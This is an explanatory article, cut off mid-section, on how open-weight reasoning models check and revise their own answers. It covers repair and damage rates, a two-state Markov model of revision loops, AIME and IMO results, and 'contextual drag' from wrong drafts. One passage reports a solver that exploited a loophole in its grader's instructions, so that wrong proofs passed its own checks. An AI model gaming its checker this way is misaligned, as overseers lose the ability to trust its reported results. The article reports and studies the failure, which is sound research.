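# How well open-weight reasoning models check, criticise and revise their own work

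## How a model checks and revises its own answer

Self-correction means having a language model review its own answer and try to write a better one. It takes more computing time but no retraining. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues note in *Contextual Drag* (2026) that developers increasingly rely on loops of criticism, checking and revision, both to train models and to run them. How often the second answer is better depends on the model, the task and the text in the model's context when it revises.

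Much of the research uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A proprietary model such as GPT-5 stays on its owner's servers, and users pay for each call. Experiments can need many thousands of calls, and Cheng and colleagues reduced their tests of proprietary models because of the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by four months on average, which is about the gap in general ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

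A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems became mainstream after January 2025 and brought large gains in hard mathematics, coding and science. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of an early open-weight example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program compared each final answer with the known correct one, and the training step made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. A further reward covered only the layout of the reply, and the reasoning that led to the answer was not graded.

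### Solving, checking and revising

The loop consists of separate calls to one model, where a call is one run on a single block of text. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version with three calls.

In the solving call, the model receives only the problem. It reasons at length, then writes a short solution, called the draft. The draft is passed on without the reasoning that led to it.

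In the checking call, the model receives the problem, the draft and an instruction to verify the draft step by step. It writes a brief report on any errors (its feedback) and ends with a verdict of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect (its self-verification).

In the revising call, the model receives the problem, the draft, the checking instruction, the report, and a new instruction to reconsider the problem and give a corrected solution. Writing the new solution with the old one in view is called refinement. The new solution becomes the draft for the next round, which leaves out the earlier texts. In this version, the model revises the draft regardless of the verdict. Other versions stop once the draft passes the check, sometimes only after several passes in a row, so a wrong draft that meets this requirement is not corrected.

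In one cycle from the traces that Liu and colleagues published, the model correctly rejected its draft and then reached the right answer, but both steps contained faulty reasoning. The problem asks for the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a certain pentagon, and for a whole number computed from that distance. The draft gave the minimum as 38 + 21√3, which makes the answer 62. The check was right to reject this, since the true minimum is 38 + 19√3, or about 70.91. But part of its evidence was another point with a supposed total of 70.07, which is impossible because it is below the true minimum. The revision then reached the correct answer, 60, but it said that the minimum depends on a certain condition and that this pentagon cannot meet that condition. Judging a checker's reasons as well as its verdict is called meta-verification.

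Reasoning models also check themselves inside a single chain of thought. This is a different activity from checking a finished draft in a later call, and skill at one does not necessarily carry over to the other. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait", and goes back to the start. This all happens within the solving call, with every abandoned step still in the model's context, and it leaves no separate verdict that a researcher could score. In a later checking call, the model has only the finished draft and must start a new chain of thought.

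The source of the information used in a revision also matters. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision that uses no information from outside the model. Outside information includes test results, a calculator's output, search results, a person's verdict, and the answer key that some early experiments used to decide when to stop revising. Stopping as soon as an answer matches the key prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so the reported gains are larger than a user without the key could get.

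### Counting repairs and damage

Accuracy before and after a revision doesn't show most of what happened in between. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 problems, checks each answer and then revises it.

| Before revision | Check accepts | Check rejects | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 54 | 6 | 57 | 3 |
| 40 wrong | 28 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| 100 in all | 82 | 18 | 65 | 35 |

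The repair rate, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that one revision makes right: 8 of 40, or 20%. The damage rate, *d*, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong: 3 of 60, or 5%. (Papers also write of improvement or recovery for the one, and of degradation or corruption for the other.) If *a* is the accuracy before the revision, the accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which in the table is 57% + 8% = 65%. The same two rates would hurt a stronger model. At a starting accuracy of 90% the revision would repair 2 answers in 100 and spoil 4.5. With these rates the gains and losses balance at 80%.

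A repair rate alone does not show that the feedback helped, because a model that ignored it and solved the problem again would also correct some wrong answers.

The true-positive rate is the share of sound solutions that the checker accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The true-negative rate is the share of flawed solutions that it rejects, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The checker's plain accuracy is 66%, only six points above what a checker with no skill would score by accepting everything. Some researchers therefore report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 45% for the checker in the table and zero for one that accepts everything.

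Readers often need to convert published figures before comparing them. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran one round of feedback and revision with DeepSeek-R1 on 30 competition problems from 2025. They report that 20% of all 30 answers went from wrong to right and 13.3% from right to wrong. The model started with 11 wrong answers and 19 right ones, so it corrected 6 of the 11 (55%) and changed 4 of the 19 to wrong ones (21%). On the 30 problems from 2024, it corrected 1 of 6 wrong answers and changed 2 of 24 right answers to wrong ones, and its score fell from 80% to 76.7%. A single answer changes each score by over three points, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

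### AIME and majority voting

Those problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that has become a common test for reasoning models. The Mathematical Association of America sets the exam, which gives students three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There were two versions of the exam in both 2024 and 2025, so each of those years has 30 problems.

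Whole-number answers make scoring easy and lucky guesses rare, but scoring checks only the final number, not the argument. The pentagon solution above earns full marks despite its contradiction. A study that relies on the AIME key alone has to treat a solution as sound if and only if its final number is right, so it may count a checker as wrong for rejecting a faulty argument.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers usually sample many attempts at each problem and report average single-attempt accuracy, which papers write as Pass@1 or Avg@K for K attempts. The same attempts can also be used to choose an answer by vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling a set of solutions, ignoring the reasoning in each, and taking the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct solutions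 tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. Suppose four of ten attempts at the pentagon problem give the correct answer, 60, and the other six give six different wrong numbers. Single-attempt accuracy is 40%, but the vote returns 60. If five of the ten had shared the mistake that leads to 62, the vote would have returned 62.

Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school word problems by sampling 40 answers per question and taking the most common one. Reasoning models also gain from this kind of voting. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with an average single attempt and 86.7% with a majority vote. The method works only where answers come from a fixed set, so that a program can tell when two of them agree, which rules out proofs and essays.

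Majority voting is the obvious alternative to the loop. One round of solving, checking and revising takes three calls, and Huang and colleagues argued that it should be compared with other methods that use equal compute, such as a vote over the same number of responses. Neither method changes the model's parameters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that sampling, voting and the amount of thinking allowed can each change a score, so a benchmark report has to name the procedure as well as the model.

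### From Self-Refine to the present dispute

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made the loop popular. One model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The prompt included all the earlier drafts and comments so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given concepts, a task where a missing concept is easy to spot and add.

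Mathematics was the exception. On grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the checking step, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so its true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it flagged, was at most 24%. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gains rose above five points, so the models could repair some of their errors once these had been identified. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that self-correction without outside feedback tended to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks.

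None of these were reasoning models in the present sense. In October 2025 Liu and colleagues claimed that open-weight reasoning models still fall short, even though they stop mid-solution to write "Wait". They wrote that future models would need to learn, among other things, to verify their own work, give constructive feedback and keep a right answer right. Their experiments are a narrow basis for such a general claim. They tested one small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 60 AIME problems, and the weakness they describe mainly concerns the nine problems that it could not solve even by majority vote.

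Researchers have drawn three conclusions from such weaknesses. Liu and colleagues think a revision loop can work despite them, because as long as revisions fix wrong answers more often than they spoil right ones, enough rounds followed by a vote will usually produce the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues think the draft itself causes a deeper problem, because a model that can see a wrong solution tends to make similar errors in its next attempt, sometimes even after correctly rejecting that solution. Other researchers blame training that rewards only final answers, and think models will check and repair their work well once developers train them to do it.

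## The view that many weak revisions can make up for poor checking

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, by Liu and colleagues, responds to a revision loop that had worked very well with proprietary models but much less well with a small open-weight one. Huang and Yang (2025) built that loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs, and described it in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. It stops based on the model's own checks. Liu and colleagues instead propose revising every draft whatever the verdict, for up to 80 rounds and in many separate runs, and replacing the checker's approval with a vote over the final answers.

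### Huang and Yang's pipeline

The model first writes a solution, then reviews and improves it in a second call. Huang and Yang added the second call because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for thinking per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. A checking call then goes through the solution step by step and lists the faults in a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete. An optional call removes mistaken complaints from the report. The model then uses the report to revise the solution, which is checked again.

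The pipeline accepts a solution after it passes five checks in a row. Liu and colleagues add that a run ends without an answer after ten failed checks in a row. One run often isn't enough, so Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure, in parallel or in sequence, until a solution is accepted.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025 with each of three proprietary models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5) and failed on the sixth with all three. In an earlier evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising. They scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang believed from long use that their checker seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure its true-positive or true-negative rate.

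### Why a small model leaves the loop too soon

Liu and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made this 8-billion-parameter model by training a Qwen3 model on chains of thought from a "teacher", the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. When a problem is too hard for such a model, both ways the pipeline can end cause trouble.

The give-up rule can end a run even when the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the checker correctly rejects every wrong draft, and each revision has a 4% chance of repairing one. A run that begins with a wrong draft ends after ten rejections, so the model gets nine revisions. The chance that all nine fail is 0.96⁹, or 69%. Those runs stop without a correct answer, although longer runs would probably have succeeded. Any passed check resets the count of failures to zero, so a checker that sometimes passed wrong drafts would let more of these runs continue.

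A poor checker raises the risk that the process will stop on a wrong draft. If each check independently has an 80% chance of passing a wrong draft, the draft has a 33% chance of passing five checks in a row. If each check has a 50% chance of passing it, that falls to 3%.

Liu and colleagues found that the give-up rule did more harm in practice. They also report that small models follow instructions inconsistently, which leads to further unplanned exits.

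### The two-state chain

Their alternative rests on a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For a given problem the draft is in one of two states, right or wrong. Revisions move it between the two at the repair rate *r* and the damage rate *d*. Liu and colleagues assume that both rates stay the same from round to round. If *a*ₙ is the chance that the draft is right after *n* rounds, then

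*a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*ₙ(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*ₙ)*r*.

This is the earlier formula for accuracy after one revision, applied over and over. The process settles when repairs and damage cancel out, which means that (1 − *a*)*r* = *ad*. Solving for *a* gives the long-run share of right answers:

*L* = *r*/(*r* + *d*).

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the chain gets there. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from *L* by 1 − *r* − *d*, so

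*a*ₙ = *L* + (1 − *r* − *d*)ⁿ(*a*₀ − *L*).

On a hard problem, *r* might be 0.04 and *d* 0.01. The long-run share of right answers is then 0.04/0.05, or 80%, even though 24 of every 25 attempts at repair fail. But each round closes only 5% of the remaining gap to that share, so a run that starts from a wrong draft has about a 32% chance of holding the right answer after 10 rounds and 79% after 80. With *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, the long-run share would also be 80%, but 10 rounds would be enough.

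After enough rounds, the first answer has almost no effect on the chance that the final answer is right. If a run starts with the right answer, that chance falls towards the same 80%, because each further round could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

If *r* is greater than *d*, *L* is above one half, and a majority vote over enough independent runs will almost certainly return the right answer. This is the core of Liu and colleagues' case. The formula does not include the accuracy of the individual check. The argument therefore holds even if the checker rejects sound drafts, passes flawed ones and writes reports that are partly nonsense, as long as a full round of checking and revising is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

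### How far the pipeline depends on its checker

In an appendix Liu and colleagues work out the matching result for the pipeline that stops on five passes. They leave out the give-up rule, which makes the chain too complicated to solve, so the result covers only the exit that mattered less in their tests. Let *F* be the chance that a wrong draft passes all five checks and *T* the chance that a right draft does. If a draft fails any of the five, the model revises it, with repair rate *r* and damage rate *d*. Starting from a wrong draft, the chance that the pipeline finally accepts a right one is, after some rearrangement,

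(1 − *F*)*rT* / [(1 − *F*)*rT* + *F*(*T* + (1 − *T*)*d*)].

Suppose that each check passes a sound solution 90% of the time, so the chance *T* of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Suppose also that a revision has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong draft and a 90% chance of keeping a right one. If each check passes a wrong draft 80% of the time, the chance *F* that a wrong draft passes all five is 33%, and the pipeline succeeds about 16% of the time. Cutting false acceptance to 50% per check lowers *F* to 3% and raises success to about 74%. Liu and colleagues also prove that success from a wrong draft cannot exceed one half when *F* is at least as large as the repair rate *r*. With a 10% repair rate, this limit applies once each check passes about 63% of wrong drafts.

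The same assumptions allow a rough comparison between a loop that always revises and one that checks first. Suppose the checking loop checks the draft once per round, keeps it if it passes, and otherwise repairs or spoils it at the rates just given. Its overall repair rate is then 10% of the share of wrong drafts that the checker rejects, and its overall damage rate is 1%.

| Wrong drafts that pass one check | Pipeline accepts a right answer | Always-revise loop, long-run share right |
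|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 67% |
| 50% | 74% | 83% |
| 30% | 97% | 88% |

Poor checking harms the always-revise loop far less than it harms the pipeline. With a good checker, however, the pipeline does better because it can stop at a right answer, while the always-revise loop keeps revising and may make that answer wrong. On these numbers, Liu and colleagues' approach helps when the checker is weak, but stopping is better when the checker is strong.

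The pipeline's figures also assume that five checks of one draft are five independent tests. If a checker that passes half of all wrong drafts always reached the same verdict on the same draft, repeating the check would add nothing, and success in the middle row would fall from 74% to 9%. Real checkers lie between these extremes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the full pipeline on 30 hard proof problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. On 28 of them, the pipeline produced a solution that got full marks in five separate calls to its own grader. Most of these solutions were completely wrong, and experts gave the pipeline 24% overall. Dang and colleagues found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions. They also suspect a more general cause, which is that the solver keeps revising in response to the grader's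 criticisms, so the draft that finally passes is fitted to what that grader misses. Five more checks by the same model offer little protection against this.

### Nine hard problems

Liu and colleagues used the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per call. When the 8B model wrote 128 independent solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, it got nine of the 60 wrong. On average, about 5% of single attempts at those nine were right.

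They then ran the always-revise loop 64 times on each problem. For the final score they pooled the drafts from the last ten rounds of every run, 640 per problem, and again took the most common answer. This solved five of the nine problems. Huang and Yang's pipeline solved two of the nine with the same model. On two of the five problems the loop solved, the pipeline's runs stopped too early, and on another they accepted wrong solutions.

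| Problem | Single attempts right | Right in the last ten rounds | Vote right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: side of a hexagon inside a triangle | 18.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| 2024: circles packed along a triangle's side | 6.3% | 65.3% | Yes |
| 2024: rectangles in a regular 12-gon | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |
| 2024: crossings of two zigzag graphs | 0% | 0% | No |
| 2025: term 2025 of a sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Yes |
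| 2025: regions of a disk cut by random lines | 7.5% | 20.0% | Yes |
| 2025: function with two equal minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | No |
| 2025: sums of three cubes divisible by 3⁷ | 0.6% | 0% | No |
| 2025: smallest total distance in a pentagon | 0% | 25.2% | Yes |

Only the first two problems fit the simple version of the theory, in which most runs end on the right answer. In the other three successes, the right answer won with 20% to 40% of the drafts because the wrong drafts were scattered over many numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a vote can succeed this way even where *d* is larger than *r*. The result is then harder to predict, because it depends on how the model's mistakes are spread as well as how often it makes them. The hexagon problem lost its original vote with 18% of the attempts right, so some wrong answer must have been at least as common, while the disk problem won its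 vote after revision with 20% right.

On three of the four problems where the loop failed, the share of right answers stayed at zero or fell close to it, even though the model had 80 chances per run to improve. If *r* is practically zero, gains do not accumulate even over a long run.

On the problems the loop solved, the vote usually became correct within the first ten rounds, long before the share of correct drafts stopped rising. A user who needed only the voted answer could often have stopped the loop much earlier.

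Across all 60 problems, the share of right answers in a single run rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on AIME 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% on AIME 2025. Going by the table, the four hard problems of 2024 account for about 4 of that year's 6.5 points, while the five hard problems of 2025 account for only about 2.4 of 9. Most of the 2025 gain therefore came from problems that the model already got right by voting. On those problems, the loop made single runs more reliable without changing the voted answer.

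Liu and colleagues stress that the 8B model, with revision and voting, outscored a single attempt by its teacher. DeepSeek gives the teacher's scores as 91.4% on AIME 2024 and 87.5% on AIME 2025. If revision lost none of the problems the small model could already solve, the vote after revision was right on 28 of 30 problems in each year, or 93.3%. But voting without revision was already right on 26 and 25 problems, or 86.7% and 83.3%. Voting alone had therefore closed much of the gap to the teacher, whose own scores did not use voting. In single runs, the small model still scored below its teacher even after 80 rounds of revision.

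The method uses a lot of compute. One run of 80 rounds takes 161 calls, and Liu and colleagues put the tokens for a run on the pentagon problem at about 10 million, close to the most that 161 calls can produce at the 64,000-token limit. The vote used 64 runs, or 10,304 calls per problem, while the plain vote that had failed used 128 calls, so the experiment doesn't show how the two compare when given equal compute.

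### The pentagon problem

The pentagon *ABCDE* has sides *AB* = 14, *BC* = 7, *CD* = 24, *DE* = 13 and *EA* = 26, with angles of 60° at *B* and *E*. *X* is the point with the smallest total distance to the corners. The contest mathematics wiki page *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 14*, from Art of Problem Solving, has several sound solutions, one of which splits the total into two parts.

The sum of the distances from *X* to *B* and *E* is smallest when *X* lies anywhere on the segment *BE*, and it then equals the segment's length, 38. The sum of the distances from *X* to *A*, *C* and *D* is smallest, at 19√3, when *X* is the Fermat point of the triangle *ACD*, where the lines to the three corners meet at angles of 120°. In this pentagon the Fermat point lies on *BE*, so one point achieves both minimums, which is not possible in most pentagons. The smallest total is therefore 38 + 19√3, or about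 70.91, and the answer to the contest question is 38 + 19 + 3 = 60.

The solution depends on that coincidence, and the model got this step wrong. Its draft placed *X* at the midpoint of *BE*. The revision described earlier moved *X* to the Fermat point and found both lower bounds, but then stated that *BX* + *EX* = 38 "is not possible in this pentagon configuration". If that were true, no point would reach a total of 38 + 19√3, so the minimum would be larger and the model's answer of 60 would be wrong.

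Liu and colleagues print a second cycle on the same problem. The draft again chose the midpoint and answered 62. The checking call searched along *BE* numerically and found a lower total, about 70.913, roughly a third of the way from *B* to *E*, where the Fermat point lies. It correctly rejected the draft, but added that this minimum could not be written in the required form, a whole number plus a multiple of a square root, although 38 + 19√3 agrees with its figure to within 0.01. The revision did not address this remark and answered 60. Its solution is internally consistent, but it claims without proof that some point on *BE* attains the minimum.

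Both revisions count as repairs when graded against an answer key. So the *r* in this experiment is the rate at which the model reaches the right number, and the rate at which it produces sound arguments could be much lower. Huang and Yang's pipeline had to produce proofs, so neither revision would have been good enough there.

On the pentagon problem, an *r* of only about 0.4% would be enough to raise the share of right drafts from zero to the observed 25% over 80 rounds, if revisions never spoiled a right answer. A model with a 0.4% chance of solving the problem afresh each time would have a 60% chance of failing all 128 attempts. The zero in the table is therefore compatible with a model that is no better at repairing a wrong pentagon draft than at starting over, and that gained from the loop only because it tended to keep a right answer once it had found one.

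### Weak points in the argument

The abstract of *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* calls convergence to a correct solution "guaranteed" as long as improvement is marginally more likely than degradation. However, only the probability of a correct answer converges, and individual runs keep switching between right and wrong answers for as long as the loop lasts. If the chance of improvement *r* is 0.011 and the chance of degradation *d* is 0.010, barely more than half of the drafts are right in the long run, and a vote over 64 runs would still fail fairly often. The guarantee also requires *r* to exceed *d*, but on at least half of the nine problems the final share of correct answers is well below one half. Much of the improvement that the theory attributes to repeated revision came from the vote, which depends on wrong answers being scattered.

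The loop also depends on some ability to check. Suppose a model copies its draft with probability *c*, whatever the draft's quality, and otherwise ignores it and solves the problem again with success rate *s*. Its repair rate is (1 − *c*)*s* and its damage rate is (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*), so its long-run share of right answers is *s*, the same as for a single attempt, and eighty rounds would bring no gain. To gain from the loop, a model has to treat right and wrong drafts differently, either by keeping right drafts more often than wrong ones or by repairing wrong drafts more often than it would solve the problem from scratch. The hexagon's rise from 18% to 80% shows that the 8B model did this on some problems. It was distinguishing good drafts from bad ones at some point in the round, even if its explicit verdicts were unreliable. The theory therefore shows that weak checking can be enough when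 it is repeated many times, but gives no reason to expect gains from a model that cannot check at all.

The assumption of constant rates is harder to judge. In the loop that Liu and colleagues use, each round starts from only the latest draft, so the next draft depends only on the present one. But the chance that a wrong draft is corrected can also depend on the kind of error it contains. Some wrong drafts contain a slip that the model will catch in the next round, while others rest on a plausible error that it makes repeatedly. Both of the published pentagon drafts, for example, contain the same midpoint error and give the same wrong answer, 62. After many rounds, the remaining errors are mostly of this repeated kind, which would lower *r*.

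Some evidence suggests that the simple model works anyway. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had published the same equation and long-run formula two months earlier, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from a single round of self-correction, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and found a close match across eight models and eight datasets. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. But they used older models, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and their revision prompt only asked the question again. They also warn that self-correction may be much more complex than their formula. Because they tested only five rounds, their results don't establish what happens over 80, where the formula matters most to Liu and colleagues.

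Even if the rates are constant, further rounds lower accuracy whenever the model's first attempt is right more often than *r*/(*r* + *d*), as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MarkovScale*. They trained small add-on networks to predict the initial accuracy and both rates for each question, and their system keeps the first answer when the predicted accuracy is above that threshold. They call the two-state chain a deliberate simplification and add a margin for its errors. Always revising therefore makes sense only for problems that the model usually gets wrong, and a user normally doesn't know in advance which ones those are.

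Liu and colleagues tested only one model, but a similar method has helped other small models. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models write eight solutions each, put every solution through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then took a vote. Across five sets of mathematics problems, this beat a plain vote over eight solutions in 18 of 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss, but it used 13 times as many model calls. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on a set of 500 contest-style problems. None of the four is a reasoning model like the one Liu and colleagues used, and every problem had a short answer, so a program could count the votes.

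A system cannot choose among proofs by voting, so it still needs a checker. The best open-weight result of this sort relies on checking more heavily than Huang and Yang did. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe entering IMO 2026 with a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. They combined the standard version with two versions they had trained further on proofs. The system produced 384 attempts at each problem in the first round. It then revised up to 16 of the best proofs per round, for at most eight rounds, and accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks.

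That design avoids both problems the 8B model had. A streak of failures does not end the search before the eight rounds are up, and the system keeps a pool of candidates, so a bad revision does not replace a good proof. If each of 16 independent checks passed a wrong proof 80% of the time, all 16 would pass it only 3% of the time. If each passed a sound proof 90% of the time, all 16 would pass it only 19% of the time, so the system would reject most sound proofs, but with hundreds of attempts it can tolerate losing some.

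It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own checkers had put the total at roughly 32, and the excess came entirely from the two failed proofs. Moshkov and colleagues had a separate panel of models grade the proofs afterwards, and it made the same error, which they take as a sign that such models share a blind spot. An open-weight model can succeed in a loop that depends on checking, at least when it has nearly 70 times the parameters of the 8B model and has had extra training. Liu and colleagues had offered their method to people who have neither a model that large nor the extra training.

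Other open-weight reasoning models may not have the favourable rates that the method needs. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B revise its answers repeatedly, its average accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a vote over independent solutions kept rising. They attribute the decline to the draft itself. In terms of the two-state chain, the model started above its long-run share of correct answers.

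## The view that models cannot reliably revise from their own drafts

Sceptics doubt that a model can reliably revise its work without outside help. In 2023 their main reason was that models could not judge their own answers. Cheng and colleagues have since attributed the problem to the draft itself. If they are right, this would be a serious problem for a loop like Liu and colleagues', in which the model sees its latest draft in every round.

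### The early case against unaided revision

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 grade-school word problems, and it solved 191. They then told it to review each answer for problems and use the review to answer again. The number of correct answers fell to 183 after one round and 178 after a second. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and that of the open-weight Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

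When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as some earlier papers had done, GPT-3.5's score rose to 84.3%. They also found a flaw in a Self-Refine test that asks the model to write text containing a list of given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, but the feedback pointed out the missing ones. When the first prompt clearly stated the requirement, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts without revising, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

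Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also suggested that a request for review, as an additional prompt, can lead a model away from its best answer. The wording of the request affected accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

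A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to write. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check the names one at a time. Revision also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning (further training on examples, often more than 100,000). Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the feedback, because models could usually revise well once they had reliable comments.

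The models in these studies were not reasoning models. Kamoi and colleagues mention o1 in a later addition to the survey. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to recognise its mistakes and try other strategies, and open-weight models with similar training followed in 2025. If poor checking had been the only obstacle, a reasoning model should do at least as well when given its own draft, identified as wrong, as when given no draft. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it does.

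### Solving a problem with a wrong draft in view

The study tested eight open-weight models on eight tasks: four sets of contest problems (AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, HMMT, each from 2024 and 2025), science questions, general-knowledge questions, code reasoning and a number puzzle. It tested three proprietary models on the contest problems only.

For each task, Cheng and colleagues first ran the open-weight models without any draft and chose the best three as reference models. They kept only the problems to which these three had given at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and 13 of the 30 from AIME 2025. Every model then solved each of these problems 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one wrong draft from a reference model, and 16 times with two wrong drafts.

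When the prompt contained a draft, the models had to check it step by step, give a verdict and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas. They therefore checked and revised in a single call, unlike in Liu and colleagues' loop. They saw only the finished drafts, without the thinking behind them.

| Model | AIME 2024: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | AIME 2025: no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
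|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |

Every draft is wrong, so the score with one draft measures how often a model corrects a wrong answer, and the score with no draft measures how often it succeeds from scratch. Cheng and colleagues call the gap between these scores "contextual drag". On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B lost two-thirds of its accuracy and Qwen3-32B more than a third. With one draft, GPT-5 lost one answer out of 160 on AIME 2024 and 12 out of 208 on AIME 2025. The Gemini figures need some caution because the published AIME 2025 scores for Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro are identical to two decimal places in all three conditions, which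 may be a copying error.

The open-weight models also lost accuracy on the other tasks. On the science questions, one wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 47.0% to 16.9% and Qwen3-32B's from 57.6% to 34.2%. Even with five attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, Qwen3-32B's chance of getting it right at least once fell from 98.8% without a draft to 67.5% with a wrong draft in view. Most exceptions were on HMMT 2024, where Qwen3-8B did slightly better with a wrong draft than without one.

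These tests are an imperfect measure of how well a model revises its own work. GPT-OSS-20B was never a reference model, so every draft it saw came from another model. Nemotron-32B was a reference model for all eight tasks, so it could be given its own drafts. Cheng and colleagues chose strong models to write the drafts because a very poor draft might lower scores simply by being poor. But a strong model's mistakes may be harder for the tested model to spot than its own.

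Other evidence suggests that a wrong answer can harm a model's performance even without a persuasive argument behind it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put bare wrong answers into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, choosing the wrong option at random for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance in mathematics and 40% in coding, and small open-weight models were affected too. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. However, the models had no instruction to check the answer, and most were not reasoning models.

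### Copying the structure of a draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure how much of a draft's reasoning a model reuses. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must combine them into an expression equal to 24, using each number once. Any such expression can be written as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. The "tree edit distance" between two expressions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces one number or operation.

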